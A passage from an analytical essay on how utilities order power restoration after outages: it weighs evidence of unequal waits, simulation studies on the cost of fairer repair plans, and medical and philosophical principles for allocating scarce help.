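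Even density, which is easy to measure, can be hard to interpret. Ganz and colleagues report shorter outages in more densely populated counties, which they consider consistent with the usual rule. But their model compares counties with the same number of customers out. In the more populous county, those customers are a smaller share of the total, so the outage starts closer to the 5% level at which the study counts it as over. If the population and the number of customers out both doubled, the two coefficients would almost cancel, and the predicted outage would be only about 2% longer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how crews chose their repairs.

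### What a dispatch log could settle

A log of every fault and crew assignment could separate many of these causes. For each fault, it would have to record when the utility learned of it, the equipment damaged, the customers downstream of it, the other repairs it depended on, the expected repair time and any hazard or critical facility. For each crew, it would have to record the location, skills and assignments, along with the reason for any change to the order.

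Researchers could then reconstruct the choice each time a crew became free. Suppose each available repair *j* has a score

*u*ⱼ = *a*(customers per repair hour) + *b*(travel time) + *c*(critical facility) + *d*(area's poverty rate)

and the chance that the dispatcher chooses it is exp(*u*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over all the repairs available at that moment. The log would be used to estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If *d* is clearly negative, repairs in poorer areas tend to wait longer than otherwise similar ones elsewhere. If *d* is close to zero, poor areas may still wait longer, but the reason is something else in the formula or in the damage. Replacing the poverty rate with the local election result would test for political favour.

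A second test is to replay the storm with the same faults and crews. If *G* is the gap in average waiting time between two groups, then

*G*(actual) = [*G*(actual) − *G*(rule)] + [*G*(rule) − *G*(comparison)] + *G*(comparison).

The first bracket is the effect of departing from the published rule, whether because of favouritism or blocked roads. The second is the effect of using that rule instead of some other order. The last term is the gap that would remain under the other order. In the two-district example, with alternation as the other order, the 24-hour gap divides into 0, 6 and 18 hours.

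None of the American studies described here reports an analysis of this kind. The Puerto Rico records come closest because they give the date and place of each deployment, but they don't list the other jobs waiting or how many customers each would reconnect. Shah notes that some researchers have used data from utilities' outage management systems. Those data are usually proprietary and often cover whole feeders, ZIP codes or counties, which makes it hard to tell who was affected. *Unequal power outages induced by natural disasters* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used nationwide outage data for individual points in China. Precise locations help distinguish one street from the next, but without crew assignments they can't show which jobs the dispatcher was choosing between.

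Even with a perfect log, researchers couldn't tell why one neighbourhood had twelve broken lines and another had four. The difference could depend on decades of spending on poles and tree trimming, so they would need maintenance and investment records too. The log would also leave out faults that the utility didn't know about.

### Does the order simply follow the network?

Utilities often reply that engineering determines who waits. In Skibell (2021), *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, a spokesperson for Oncor, the largest distribution company in Texas, said that only critical infrastructure and engineering considerations had determined where it cut power, and denied that wealthy parts of Dallas had kept their power. To explain why the downtown skyline was lit while East Austin, a historically Black and Latino area, was dark, Austin's utility said that switching off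 the downtown network would also have cut off a medical centre, a COVID-19 care site and city hall.

The Austin explanation is plausible, since protecting a critical facility often protects its neighbours too. It could also apply elsewhere, if critical facilities tend to be in whiter areas. Shah tested this across Texas and found that a critical facility in a block group reduced the odds of an outage by about 16%, too little to explain the racial gap. That is evidence against the utilities' explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a hospital's feeder can run through several block groups and the study counted only the hospital's own block group as having a critical facility. A map of the feeders would show how many other homes were protected.

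The reply given after a storm combines a physical constraint with a preference for reconnecting the most customers, as the defence of Nashville's queue did. In the two-district example, the network would have allowed any order.

Outsiders have had little means of checking the utilities' explanation. According to Skibell, Texas had no rule in February 2021 requiring utilities to show whom they had cut off and why, although the state regulator was starting an investigation. The utilities had feeder maps and switching records that could have supported their explanation. Without those records, a general appeal to engineering is weak evidence, because a company that had treated some neighbourhoods unfairly could say the same thing.

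### Intended and predictable disparities

A disparity is intended if people adopt a rule in order to make some group wait longer, such as a rule that sends crews to the governor's supporters first. It is predictable if the rule has another purpose but anyone who applied it to the existing network could foresee which group would wait longer. For example, reconnecting the most customers first would predictably delay poor households where they mostly live at the ends of long rural lines.

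An intended disparity and a predictable one can have the same effect on a household, but detecting them takes different evidence. An investigator looking for an intended disparity could compare faults that are alike in every respect the rule mentions, check whether the group a household belongs to still affects the order, and then look for instructions or messages that explain why. A utility looking for a predictable disparity could run its rule on past storms, or on simulated damage to its own network, and see who comes last. It could do this before the next storm, without accusing anyone of bias.

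Ganz and colleagues describe the usual restoration procedures as "procedurally fair" but warn that they could make existing inequalities worse. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues go further and call the procedures "unequal by design". If "by design" means that somebody wanted vulnerable communities to wait, the evidence supports this claim less well than it supports Ganz and colleagues' warning. The main exception is the possible favouring of the governor's towns, for which the evidence is suggestive.

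The remedy also depends on whether the inequality comes from dispatchers' favouritism or from the rule itself. A utility could stop dispatchers from favouring certain towns by having software apply the published rule exactly and record every override, but the software would still send crews to dense areas first. In Puerto Rico, the estimated difference between urban and non-urban areas was about twelve times the difference between the governor's towns and the opposition's, so automating the rule could have removed the favouritism and left most of the inequality in place.

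A utility that hasn't checked who its rule puts last can truthfully say it didn't intend any disparity that results. If it checks, finds a disparity and keeps the rule, it is accepting that disparity. It might have good reasons, for example that every alternative would leave more people in danger, but it would need to give those reasons instead of pointing out that the formula doesn't mention income or race.

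## What does a fairer order cost?

A utility that keeps a rule with unequal results may argue that a fairer one would leave more people without power. Researchers have tested this in simulations and found anything from no increase in outages to outages many times the smallest possible. Most of the variation comes from what they count as fair, what is scarce in the simulation, and which plan they compare the fairer one with.

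Horizontal fairness means giving affected places similar service, while vertical fairness means giving more to places where the same outage does more harm. The price of fairness is the share of total performance that a plan gives up to reach a fairer distribution.

### Fairness as a formula

Restoration models usually divide a network into points, each of which may supply one large building or hundreds of homes. Let *y*ᵢ be the average share of its demand that point *i* receives during the restoration. A point with full power for 6 hours of a 24-hour restoration and none otherwise has *y*ᵢ = 0.25. Let *H*ᵢ be the point's hours without power, with partial service counted in proportion, and *s*ᵢ its vulnerability score.

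| Objective | Formula | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Minimise Σ(generation cost × energy served + value of lost load × energy not served) | Every megawatt-hour, equally if the value of lost load is the same everywhere |
| Max-min | Maximise the smallest *y*ᵢ | Only the worst-served point |
| Alpha-fairness | Maximise Σ*y*ᵢ¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), or Σlog *y*ᵢ if α = 1 | Every point, but badly served ones more |
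| Vulnerability-weighted shortfall | Minimise the largest *s*ᵢ*H*ᵢ | Only the point with the highest product of score and hours |

In alpha-fairness, the value of a little more service at point *i* is proportional to 1/*y*ᵢᵅ, where *y*ᵢ is the share of that point's demand being met. If one point gets 25% of its demand and another gets 75%, a small gain at the first counts three times as much when α = 1 and nine times as much when α = 2. As α grows, the objective approaches max-min.

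Other formulas measure how even a finished plan is. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, use two of them. For amounts *x*ᵢ at *n* points,

Gini = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / ((*n* − 1)Σ*x*ᵢ), with the first sum over all pairs

Jain = (Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n*Σ*x*ᵢ²)

When all the amounts are equal, the Gini coefficient is 0 and Jain's index is 1. When one point has everything, the Gini coefficient is 1 and Jain's index is 1/*n*.

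Gini and Jain scores depend heavily on whether they are calculated from service or from losses. Suppose ten points have equal demand and one of them loses all its power. Calculated from service, Gini is 0.11 and Jain is 0.9, which looks nearly fair. Calculated from losses, Gini is 1 and Jain is 0.1, the most unfair result possible. Cutting off the other nine points as well would make both loss scores perfect, because every point would then have the same loss.

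### Six broken lines and ten crew members

Mao and colleagues simulated 24 hours of restoration on their 33-point network, starting at 8 a.m. Six broken lines split the network into seven areas. One area still has grid power, and two have enough local generation for themselves. A fourth has a generator, solar panels and batteries, but these meet only part of its high demand. The other three have no power. The repairs require 205 crew-hours, so ten crew members need at least 20.5 hours to finish them.

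In the cheapest plan, the crew first reconnects the two dark areas with the most demand, then works on the large, partly supplied area. The third dark area has no power for 17 hours. The max-min plan starts with the same two repairs but fixes the third area's line next, which cuts its blackout to 10 hours. In exchange, parts of the large area lose more of their power between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m., after solar output has dropped.

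No repair order could get the worst blackout below ten hours. The three dark areas need 35, 20 and 40 crew-hours of work, 95 in total, before they can all receive power. Ten crew members need nine and a half hours to do that work, and the model reconnects lines only on the hour. To shorten the worst blackout further, the utility would need more crew members or a local source of power.

The max-min plan raises the cost by 52.4%, from $14,709 to $22,410. The same lost energy gives the plan a price of fairness of 0.058, which means that customers receive 5.8% less electricity in total.

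### What the 52.4% consists of

Cost in this model means $73 for each megawatt-hour that customers receive and $2,000 for each one they go without. It doesn't include wages, trucks or new equipment. The published costs and price of fairness imply the following amounts of energy:

| Measure | Cheapest plan | Max-min plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy served | 69.3 MWh | 65.3 MWh | −5.8% |
| Energy not served | 4.8 MWh | 8.8 MWh | +83% |
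| Cost | $14,709 | $22,410 | +52.4% |
| Third dark area's blackout | 17 hours | 10 hours | −41% |

The extra $7,701 is a modeled cost that nobody would be billed for. The model counts about $7,990 for the harm to customers who go without four megawatt-hours of electricity, then subtracts the roughly $290 the utility saves by not generating it.

The $2,000 figure doesn't affect which plan is cheapest, because the cheapest plan is always the one that leaves the least energy unserved, as long as the value of lost load is the same everywhere and higher than $73. It does affect how much more expensive the fairer plan looks. With the same two plans, the increase would be about 37% at $1,000 per megawatt-hour and about 78% at $20,000, a value closer to the British and Australian survey results.

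This can have a perverse effect if a regulator limits the extra cost, because assuming that outages do people less harm can make room for the fairer plan. At $2,000, the max-min plan exceeds a limit of 50%, but at $1,000 it would meet a limit of 40%.

Assigning the same value to a megawatt-hour at every location is the value choice that does affect the repair order. Suppose the third dark area receives one more megawatt-hour under the max-min plan while everyone else loses five. If planners valued a megawatt-hour there at more than five times as much as one elsewhere, the max-min plan would cost less than the plan with the 17-hour blackout, even though the crews, the damage and the electricity had not changed.

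### Paying more for less fairness

Mao and colleagues also tried several values of α, with and without a limit on cost. The table shows service at the worst-served point as the equivalent number of hours of full power.

| Plan | Extra cost | Price of fairness | Worst-served point | Jain index, on service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0% | 0 | 7 hours | 0.933 |
| Alpha-fair with a cost limit | 8.6% | 0.010 | 10 hours | 0.956 |
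| α = 1, no limit | 54.0% | 0.060 | 9 hours | 0.970 |
| α = 2, no limit | 87.7% | 0.097 | 14 hours | 0.975 |
| α = 5, no limit | 75.0% | 0.083 | 14 hours | 0.981 |
| Max-min, no limit | 52.4% | 0.058 | 14 hours | 0.967 |

The 8.6% plan is the most useful result for a utility with little room for extra cost. It gives the worst-served point three more hours of power for $1,270, or about $420 an hour. Moving from there to the max-min plan adds four more hours at about $1,610 each. Mao and colleagues tried limits of 25%, 40% and 50% on the extra cost. These objectives produced the 8.6% plan at all three limits for every value of α tested, so a utility would not have gained from raising its limit within that range.

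The unlimited plan with α = 1 costs far more than the 8.6% plan and leaves the worst-served point with an hour less service. This is consistent with its objective, which adds up gains at all 32 points with demand, and service across those points is more even. But an operator who mainly wants to protect the worst-served point would do better with the 8.6% plan.

A larger α does not always raise the price of fairness. Max-min puts the most weight on the worst-served point, yet it has the lowest price of fairness of the four plans without a limit. Mao and colleagues attribute this to differences in demand. The fairness objectives compare percentages, so raising service from 40% to 50% counts the same at a small point as at a large one, while the price of fairness depends on megawatt-hours. When Mao and colleagues gave every point the same demand, the price of fairness no longer fell as α rose.

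Max-min probably also benefits from the way the model breaks ties. After finding the best possible service for the worst-off point, the model picks the cheapest plan that provides it. Many plans may meet that one requirement, whereas a plan with α = 2 has to keep the best total score across all the points.

The test with equal demand also shows that the two measures of cost can rise by very different amounts. The max-min plan's price of fairness was 0.142, more than twice as high as in the original test, but its extra cost was 56.4%, only slightly higher. The percentage rose less because even the lowest-cost plan left much more energy unserved with equal demand, so the fairer plan's additional losses were compared with a larger baseline.

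### Adding vulnerability

For vertical fairness, Mao and colleagues gave each point a random vulnerability score from 1 to 5. The results therefore show how the rule behaves, but not whom it would help in a real town, even one with reliable scores.

The lowest achievable maximum for a point's score multiplied by its hours without power was 30. A point with a score of 5 can then be without power for up to six hours, and a point with a score of 3 for up to ten. A rule meant to protect vulnerable places can leave others with no protection, since a point with a score of 1 could lack power for all 24 hours and its product would be only 24.

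Mao and colleagues deal with this by requiring each point to keep a minimum fraction of the service it would get under a horizontally fair plan. With that minimum set at 75% of the service in the α = 2 plan, the model matched the best possible result for vulnerability and the best possible service for the worst-off point. It cost 76.5% more than the cheapest plan, compared with 87.7% more for the α = 2 plan. Part of the improvement came from dividing power differently in the evening, when one point with a score of 5 kept its full supply and two nearby points with scores of 1 lost more of theirs.

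Without a floor, a limit on cost led to these results:

| Limit on extra cost | Extra cost of the chosen plan | Longest outage allowed at a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 13 hours |
| 40% | 30.4% | 12 hours |
| 50% | 49.4% | 9 hours |
| None | 76.4% | 6 hours |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 25 percentage points of cost and saves one hour. Moving from the second to the third adds 19 points and saves three hours. Mao and colleagues prove that the cost per hour saved can't fall like this if only the division of power changes. A discrete decision has to change too, such as which line the crew repairs next or when a battery charges. A utility that stopped at the 40% limit because of its poor return would miss the better return at the next limit.

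Meeting the floor can also use up all the leeway a limit allows. With the 75% floor, the plan under each of the three limits cost 8.6% more and allowed 14 hours without power at a score of 5.

Horizontal and vertical fairness can agree simply because damage limits how power can be shared. Suppose two places each need one megawatt-hour, only one is available, and their vulnerability scores are 2 and 1. Max-min gives each place half. The vulnerability rule gives the first place two thirds and the second one third, which makes vulnerability times unmet demand equal for both (2 × ⅓ = 1 × ⅔). Now suppose a damaged line limits the first place to 40% of its demand. Both rules then give it 40% and the other place 60%. Repairing the line would help the more vulnerable place, but the two rules would again divide the power differently.

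### When the total can't change

Some studies find that restoring power more fairly involves no trade-off, usually because the amount of electricity is fixed. In *Equitable Power Grid Restoration Considering Decision Maker's Risk Tolerance*, Sabzi, Lim and colleagues simulate rebuilding a transmission grid after a blackout. Their model splits the grid into sections, each with one black-start generator. It is designed to even out losses between sections and between the points within each one.

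They compare sections using a version of the Theil index. If there are *K* sections and section *k* has a share *q*ₖ of the total load shed, the index is Σ*q*ₖ ln(*Kq*ₖ). It is zero when all sections lose the same amount.

In three of the four main comparisons, the fairer plan shed exactly as much load as the ordinary one, because the generators were already running at full capacity and only the distribution of power could change. In the fourth, it shed less. The average percentage of demand lost per point fell from 15% to 5% in one comparison and by one to three percentage points in the others. Under different assumptions about which lines had survived, the fairer plan sometimes shed slightly more load than the ordinary one.

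The average percentage loss per point can fall while the total loss stays the same. Suppose one point needs 80 megawatts, two others need 10 each, and supply is 20 megawatts short. Cutting off both small points covers the shortage, with an average loss of 67% per point. Taking all 20 megawatts from the large point instead cuts its supply by a quarter and brings the average loss down to 8%. Sabzi and colleagues describe a case like this, in which the ordinary plan left two smaller points without power for most of the last six hours. The fairer plan took all the losses from a larger point, which kept a partial supply.

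Whether that is fairer to people depends on who is at each point. If the large point serves 8,000 homes and can only switch them on or off, losing a quarter of its supply leaves 2,000 homes without power. Cutting off both small points would leave the same number without power if they served 1,000 homes each. The percentages would improve a great deal, but the number of homes with power would stay the same.

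In a Colorado thesis on sending mobile batteries to vulnerable customers after a disaster, Dugan also found that energy shifted towards people who needed it more, with no loss in the total restored. It is plausible that the total didn't fall, since a charged battery can deliver the same energy wherever a truck takes it, provided customers there can use it all. But the customers who would otherwise have had the battery went without it.

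### When the starting point is poor

Making a plan fairer can even appear to improve its overall performance if the original plan was inefficient. Dehghani and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a territory among five repair crews. The ordinary rule assigns each fault to the nearest depot. The fairer rule takes the squared distance from a location to each depot *i*, subtracts an adjustable number *w*ᵢ, and assigns the location to the depot with the lowest result. Raising *w*ᵢ enlarges the area covered by that depot's crew. The method adjusts these numbers until all the areas have the same expected workload.

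The nearest-depot rule assigned one crew 116 faults and another 58, while the fairer rule assigned each crew between 86 and 95. Under the fairer rule, the longest reported wait fell by about seven minutes, from 4.55 hours to 4.43, and the shortest rose by about 12 minutes, from 3.99 hours to 4.19. After 30 simulated days, the cumulative share of load not served was about 2% under the fairer rule and 12% under the ordinary one.

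Fairness and total service could plausibly both have improved. The crews had enough work to keep them busy 99% of the time, so a crew with more than its share would fall steadily behind while another stood idle. The sixfold drop in unserved load is harder to accept, because the change in waits is too small to explain it. The reported standard deviations of the waits, 6.0 and 2.9, are also larger than the range between the shortest and longest waits, so they can't be in the same units. The study doesn't include a plan that minimises total outage time, so it can't show how much outage time fairness adds.

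*Fair and Reliable Reconnections for Temporary Disruptions in Electric Distribution Networks* (Hettle, Gupta and Molzahn, 2021) uses a much larger test case, a synthetic model of Greensboro, North Carolina, with 145,052 points. It covers single faults that self-healing switches can bypass. Each switch waits for a preset time and then closes if one side still has no power, so choosing the waiting times means choosing an order of reconnection.

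One study compared two ordinary objectives, neither of which mentions fairness. The first was the average time to reconnect after a fault, regardless of how much demand the fault had cut off, and the second was a version of SAIDI that weights each point by its demand. Switching from the first to the second cut the expected outage at large commercial and industrial points from 3.86 time steps to 2.57 and raised it at the other, mostly residential points from 2.70 to 2.91. A study that started from the second objective would therefore report a switch to the first as a gain in fairness at the expense of a worse SAIDI, but a study that started from the first would have no such tradeoff to report.

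Hettle and colleagues then changed which lines normally carry power and which stay open as spares. In one part of the city, expected outages were initially 53.3% longer at residential points than at industrial ones, and the new layout reduced the gap to 12.3%. In another part, it reduced SAIDI by 43% and the energy lost in the wires by 85%. Gains this large suggest that the synthetic network's original layout was far from optimal, so a utility with a well-planned network should expect smaller gains. The 12.3% figure also comes from an area with only eight industrial points. Still, a utility may be able to reduce inequality by changing its switches and layout before a fault, when no customer has to wait longer for another's benefit.

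### Cutting people off to make losses equal

Sundar and colleagues report the highest prices of fairness. They simulated 9,765 patterns of damage, each with five broken lines, on a 14-point transmission network. Their model allocates the remaining power but makes no repairs. They define the price of fairness as the extra load shed divided by the minimum the operator had to shed. By that definition, the max-min plan in the 33-point test would have a price of 0.83 instead of 0.058.

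When Sundar and colleagues minimised the largest loss at any point, total load shedding reached eleven times the necessary amount in the worst case. That objective permits a pointless kind of equality. Suppose damage makes a 5-megawatt loss unavoidable at one point. Cutting 5 megawatts from each of ten other points raises the total loss from 5 megawatts to 55 but leaves the largest loss unchanged, so the two plans score equally. Mao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the plan with the smallest total loss among those that are equally good for the worst-off point.

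Sundar and colleagues also minimised Σ*d*ᵢᵖ, where *d*ᵢ is the load shed at point *i* and a larger *p* puts more weight on the largest losses. They report maximum prices of 4.38 for *p* = 2, about 102 for *p* = 3 and about 7,280 for *p* = 10. These figures can't be right if the computer found the true optimum. Let *L* be the *p*-th root of Σ*d*ᵢᵖ. The total loss at *n* points is at least *L* and at most *n*¹⁻¹ᐟᵖ times *L*. The fair plan has the smallest possible *L*, so its total loss is at most *n*¹⁻¹ᐟᵖ times the minimum total. Even with 11 points, the price is at most 2.3 for *p* = 2 and 7.7 for *p* = 10.

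The likely cause is numerical error. A loss of 0.01 raised to the tenth power is 10⁻²⁰, which is far below the tolerance of ordinary optimisation software, so the software may stop at a plan that sheds load unnecessarily. Sundar and colleagues conclude that fairness can increase load shedding prohibitively under these objectives, but their largest figures are poor evidence for it.

The method they recommend has a more believable range of prices. It minimises total load shedding subject to

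(1 − ε + ε√*n*) × √(Σ*d*ᵢ²) ≤ Σ*d*ᵢ

where the operator picks ε between 0 (no requirement) and 1 (equal losses everywhere). The maximum price rose from 0.24 at ε = 0.1 to 1.42 at 0.5 and 4.02 at 0.9. A stricter requirement can never reduce the total shed, so an operator can tighten it gradually and see what each step costs. At ε = 0.9, however, no plan could meet the requirement in 1,715 of the 9,765 cases. The requirement also applies to losses, so where damage has isolated one point, the only way to comply may be to cut off others who could have had power.

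When Sundar and colleagues doubled the priority weights of two loads, the losses mostly moved to other points, so the average Gini index for losses barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85. Combining the weights with the fairness requirement worked better. At ε = 0.6, the weights cut the two loads' share of all load shedding from 17.9% to 2.5%, while the requirement kept the remaining losses from concentrating on a few points. A utility can therefore protect a hospital and still spread the rest of a shortage widely.

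### What the test networks leave out

A utility couldn't apply any of these figures directly to its own territory. The 52.4% comes from a single pattern of damage with six repairs. Moving one repair delays others by hours, so the figure changes in large jumps. With hundreds of smaller faults, a dispatcher might help a badly served area in many steps that each delay other repairs only slightly, or might find that the area needs dozens of repairs. A case with only six faults can't show which of these is more likely.

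Mao and colleagues also assume that the operator knows all the damage and repair times at the start, that the transmission grid can supply whatever the local network can carry, and that crews spend no time travelling. If some faults go unreported, a max-min rule applied to the known ones could send crews to the wrong places, and the calculated price of fairness would also be wrong. Dehghani and colleagues allow for unknown faults but spread them evenly across the territory, which ignores the possibility that one district has older lines or more trees.

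The 33-point model also ignores energy lost in the lines and sets no minimum voltage, so some of its plans might not work on a real network. It lets the operator supply any fraction of a point's demand. Part of its gain in vertical fairness came from giving full power to one vulnerable street while cutting back the next, which a utility that can switch only whole feeders couldn't do.

The fairness formulas that Mao and colleagues use also ignore when the hours without power occur. The researchers prove that two plans get the same fairness score if each point receives the same total service. Ten separate hours without power therefore count the same as ten in a row, although a resident's backup battery might cover only the separate ones.

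## What is a good reason for being restored first?

To decide whether a fairer restoration order is worth its drawbacks, a utility needs a reason to give one place power before another. Doctors have argued over such reasons for decades because they have to share out organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examined eight principles in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* and found none sufficient by itself. Some omit important considerations but can still form part of a good rule. Any rule that includes the others is unfair, because they allow irrelevant considerations such as wealth.

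Persad and colleagues also reject the idea that "medical need" can settle scientifically which patients should have priority. Doctors can estimate how likely a patient is to survive, but deciding how much that should count takes an ethical judgement. Deciding how much weight to give the "system restoration requirements" that PA Consulting cited to defend Nashville's priorities also takes an ethical judgement.

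### Six candidate reasons

One reason to restore a place first is to minimise the total harm from the outage. This treats everyone's losses alike, and Persad and colleagues think that saving more lives, other things being equal, hardly needs defending. But losses differ in size, and if a utility adds up every spoiled dinner and missed programme, a large enough suburb will outrank a patient whose ventilator is about to stop.

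A utility could instead start with whoever is worst off. A serious loss to someone in danger seems to matter more than a small loss to someone who is coping and may manage for a while without help. But urgency is a poor guide when a repair can't be finished in time. Suppose one patient has two hours of battery left and lives on a line that takes 12 hours to repair, while another has ten hours left and lives on a line that takes eight. The crew can't restore the first patient's power in time, but it can restore the second's, only if it starts with that line. Persad and colleagues similarly object that treating the sickest patients first ignores how much the treatment would help.

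To treat everyone equally, an operator can rotate a power shortage so that everyone is off for the same number of hours. Crews can't divide repairs this way, so the nearest equivalent is a lottery that gives each repair the same chance of going first. Lotteries need little information, are hard to corrupt and stop small differences between people from having large effects. But equal treatment can ignore need. A two-hour cut is an inconvenience in most homes but an emergency for a patient whose battery lasts one hour. Persad and colleagues reject serving whoever reported first, which may look like a lottery, because it favours people who are well informed and well connected.

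Another approach is to guarantee everyone a minimum before anyone gets more. The first kilowatt in a home usually does the most good, since it can run a fridge, some lights and a phone charger. Davis, Park and colleagues surveyed 483 households in the north-eastern United States about a ten-day blackout in very cold weather. They were willing to pay $1.70 to $2.30 per kilowatt-hour for a small backup supply to their own homes.

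Suppose an isolated town has 10 megawatts for 10,000 homes that normally use 40 megawatts. The operator could give each home full power for six hours a day or one kilowatt all day. A steady kilowatt would suit someone with an oxygen machine much better, but the operator would need equipment that can limit each home's use. Baik, Davis and Morgan (2017) describe how local generators, automated switches and smart meters could keep high-priority loads running in a long blackout. They note that utilities would have to invest in this equipment despite uncertain benefits.

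A guarantee can also misdirect crews. If a utility promises that no home will be without power for more than three days, it may have to take a crew off a line serving 500 homes to reach an empty holiday cabin before the deadline.

Water plants, hospitals and control rooms have a claim to priority because other people depend on them. Persad and colleagues point out that giving priority to essential health workers doesn't imply that their lives are worth more, since the aim is to help the people they treat. But many organisations can call themselves essential. In Puerto Rico, utility officials told Tormos-Aponte and colleagues that pharmaceutical factories and large commercial properties were priorities, citing a shortage of medical supplies and the outage's effect on the economy. The shortage is a good reason to give priority to a factory that makes a scarce medicine, but not to a shopping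 centre.

One advantage of willingness to pay is that it draws on what customers know about their own losses. A bakery with full ovens would bid more than one that had closed for the day, and the utility could spend the money on more crews. This may be a good way to choose between two businesses when only money is at stake. But it favours the richer of two patients, and Persad and colleagues don't consider ability to pay a plausible basis for allocating life-saving treatment. Using the value of lost load instead of actual bids doesn't solve the problem. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) argues that such measures consistently underestimate the effects of outages on people in disadvantaged communities.

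### Three thousand homes or three patients

Suppose one crew has two broken lines to repair, and each repair takes six hours. Line A serves 3,000 homes where people are bored, uncomfortable and losing food. Line B serves 20 homes, three of which have a patient on a ventilator with eight hours of battery left. If the crew starts with B, the 3,000 homes wait six hours longer. If it starts with A, the batteries run out four hours before power returns.

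| Reason for priority | Line to repair first |
|---|---|
| Least total harm | A, unless the danger to each patient counts for more than 5,960 home-hours without power |
| Worst off first | B |
| Equal chances | Either, by a coin toss |
| Guaranteed minimum | B, if the minimum includes power for medical equipment |
| Keeping others alive | No answer, unless someone on one of the lines provides an essential service |
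| Willingness to pay | A, if each ordinary home would pay $10 and the patients can't pay nearly $10,000 each |

Most people would probably start with line B. The right choice would be less clear if line A served 3 million homes. Philosophers call this the problem of aggregation, which is whether small losses to many people can add up to outweigh a grave loss to a few.

In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé retell the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known case of Jones, who is receiving agonising electric shocks after an accident in a broadcasting station. Turning off the power would save him, but countless viewers would miss the end of the World Cup final. It seems right to save Jones however many people are watching. Yet it also seems right to save 1,000 people from full-body paralysis rather than one person from death, so numbers appear to matter in some cases.

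Some philosophers go further and deny that numbers matter even when the harms are equal. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Munoz, 2022) discusses John Taurek's view that the survival of five people is not better than the survival of one other person. A dispatcher who accepted this view would have no reason to send a crew to five patients before one.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) defends a middle position, often called limited aggregation. Smaller losses can add up to outweigh a grave one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. The test is to imagine facing the smaller loss and ask whether one could permissibly avoid it rather than save a stranger from the grave one. Someone facing paraplegia could permissibly save themselves instead of a stranger who would otherwise die, so paraplegia is relevant to death.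 Nobody could permissibly let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. By the same test, nobody could permissibly let a stranger's ventilator stop to keep a fridge cold, so the spoiled food on line A would count for nothing against the patients on line B.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. People with an interest in the question were probably more likely to answer, so these figures may not be representative even of philosophers.

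Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are unknowingly committed to the opposite conclusion, that one death is better than five million moderate headaches. They would accept that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. They would also accept that it is better for five million people to take this risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these comparisons or deny that together they imply it.

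The argument matters for outages because the losses in a blackout are rarely all mild. People light candles, fall on dark stairs and run generators indoors. Suppose a six-hour delay causes a death in one of every 100,000 homes on line A. With 3,000 homes, that is 0.03 deaths on average, far fewer than the three on line B if all three ventilators stop. With 3 million homes, it is 30 deaths, ten times as many as on line B. The crew could then start with line A to save lives, even if it gave no weight to minor losses such as spoiled food. Voorhoeve similarly argues that public health systems can justify treating colds because a few turn into life-threatening infections. A utility that estimates the deaths and serious injuries on each line will therefore face fewer decisions that depend on who is right about aggregation, although its estimates will be rough.

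Limited aggregation would also be awkward to program, because an extra option can change a rescuer's decision even if the rescuer doesn't take it. In an example that Voorhoeve discusses, losing a finger counts against paraplegia but not against death. A rescuer who can either save a billion people from losing a finger or save 1,000 from paraplegia should save the fingers. If the rescuer could also save one person's life, the fingers would stop counting, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia instead.

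Critics find this absurd, but Voorhoeve compares it to keeping a promise. Someone who has promised a friend their spare room may not break the promise for their own comfort, but may break it to house an asylum seeker. Even if this defence succeeds, no fixed set of weights could reproduce the rule, because which of two repairs comes first could depend on what other repairs are waiting.

Repeated choices cause further trouble. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) responds to Joe Horton's objection that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results over several decisions. Wu traces the conflict to certain principles about choice over time and rejects them. But restoration consists of hundreds of linked decisions, and a dispatcher who treats each six-hour delay as mild could delay the same homes ten times, leaving them without heat for sixty extra hours, which is not a mild loss. A utility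 can avoid this mistake by judging each home's total wait.

Philosophers still disagree about aggregation. Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later said his discussion of aggregation seemed the least satisfactory part of his book. Kowalczyk (2024) raises another difficulty for limited aggregation in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, while Mann (2026) defends the view against prominent objections.

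A separate question is whether small losses should break a tie between grave ones. Suppose two lines each serve one patient in the same danger, and one line also serves 300 other homes. Most utilities would start with that line. Bourguignon and Mossé explain why some philosophers would toss a coin instead. A coin toss gives each patient an even chance of living, and a minor benefit to other people is too weak a reason to take that chance away. By this reasoning, a loss that could never outweigh a death, such as the loss of a hand, might still be serious enough to break the tie.

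Oregon's experience around 1990 suggests that many people object when a formula adds up small benefits without limit. The state ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide which ones to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer people. The ranking put tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis, as Voorhoeve recounts. It also put treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches well above treatment for cystic fibrosis, according to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991). A cheap treatment with a small benefit can rank high on such a list for the same reason that a 20-minute repair can rank high under Smith's rule.

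Coffman explains that Oregon's commission later ranked broad categories of care using public input and its own judgement. Within each category, it ranked treatments by effectiveness and effect on health, and used cost only to break ties. The earlier ranking had outraged the public, and a utility whose software put many quick, minor repairs ahead of a life-saving one could expect a similar reaction, though the outrage doesn't prove that Oregon's formula was wrong.

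### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A doctor can give a bed to one patient, but a crew that repairs a line restores power to everyone on it. If the crew starts with line B, 17 ordinary homes get power early because three patients live on the same line.

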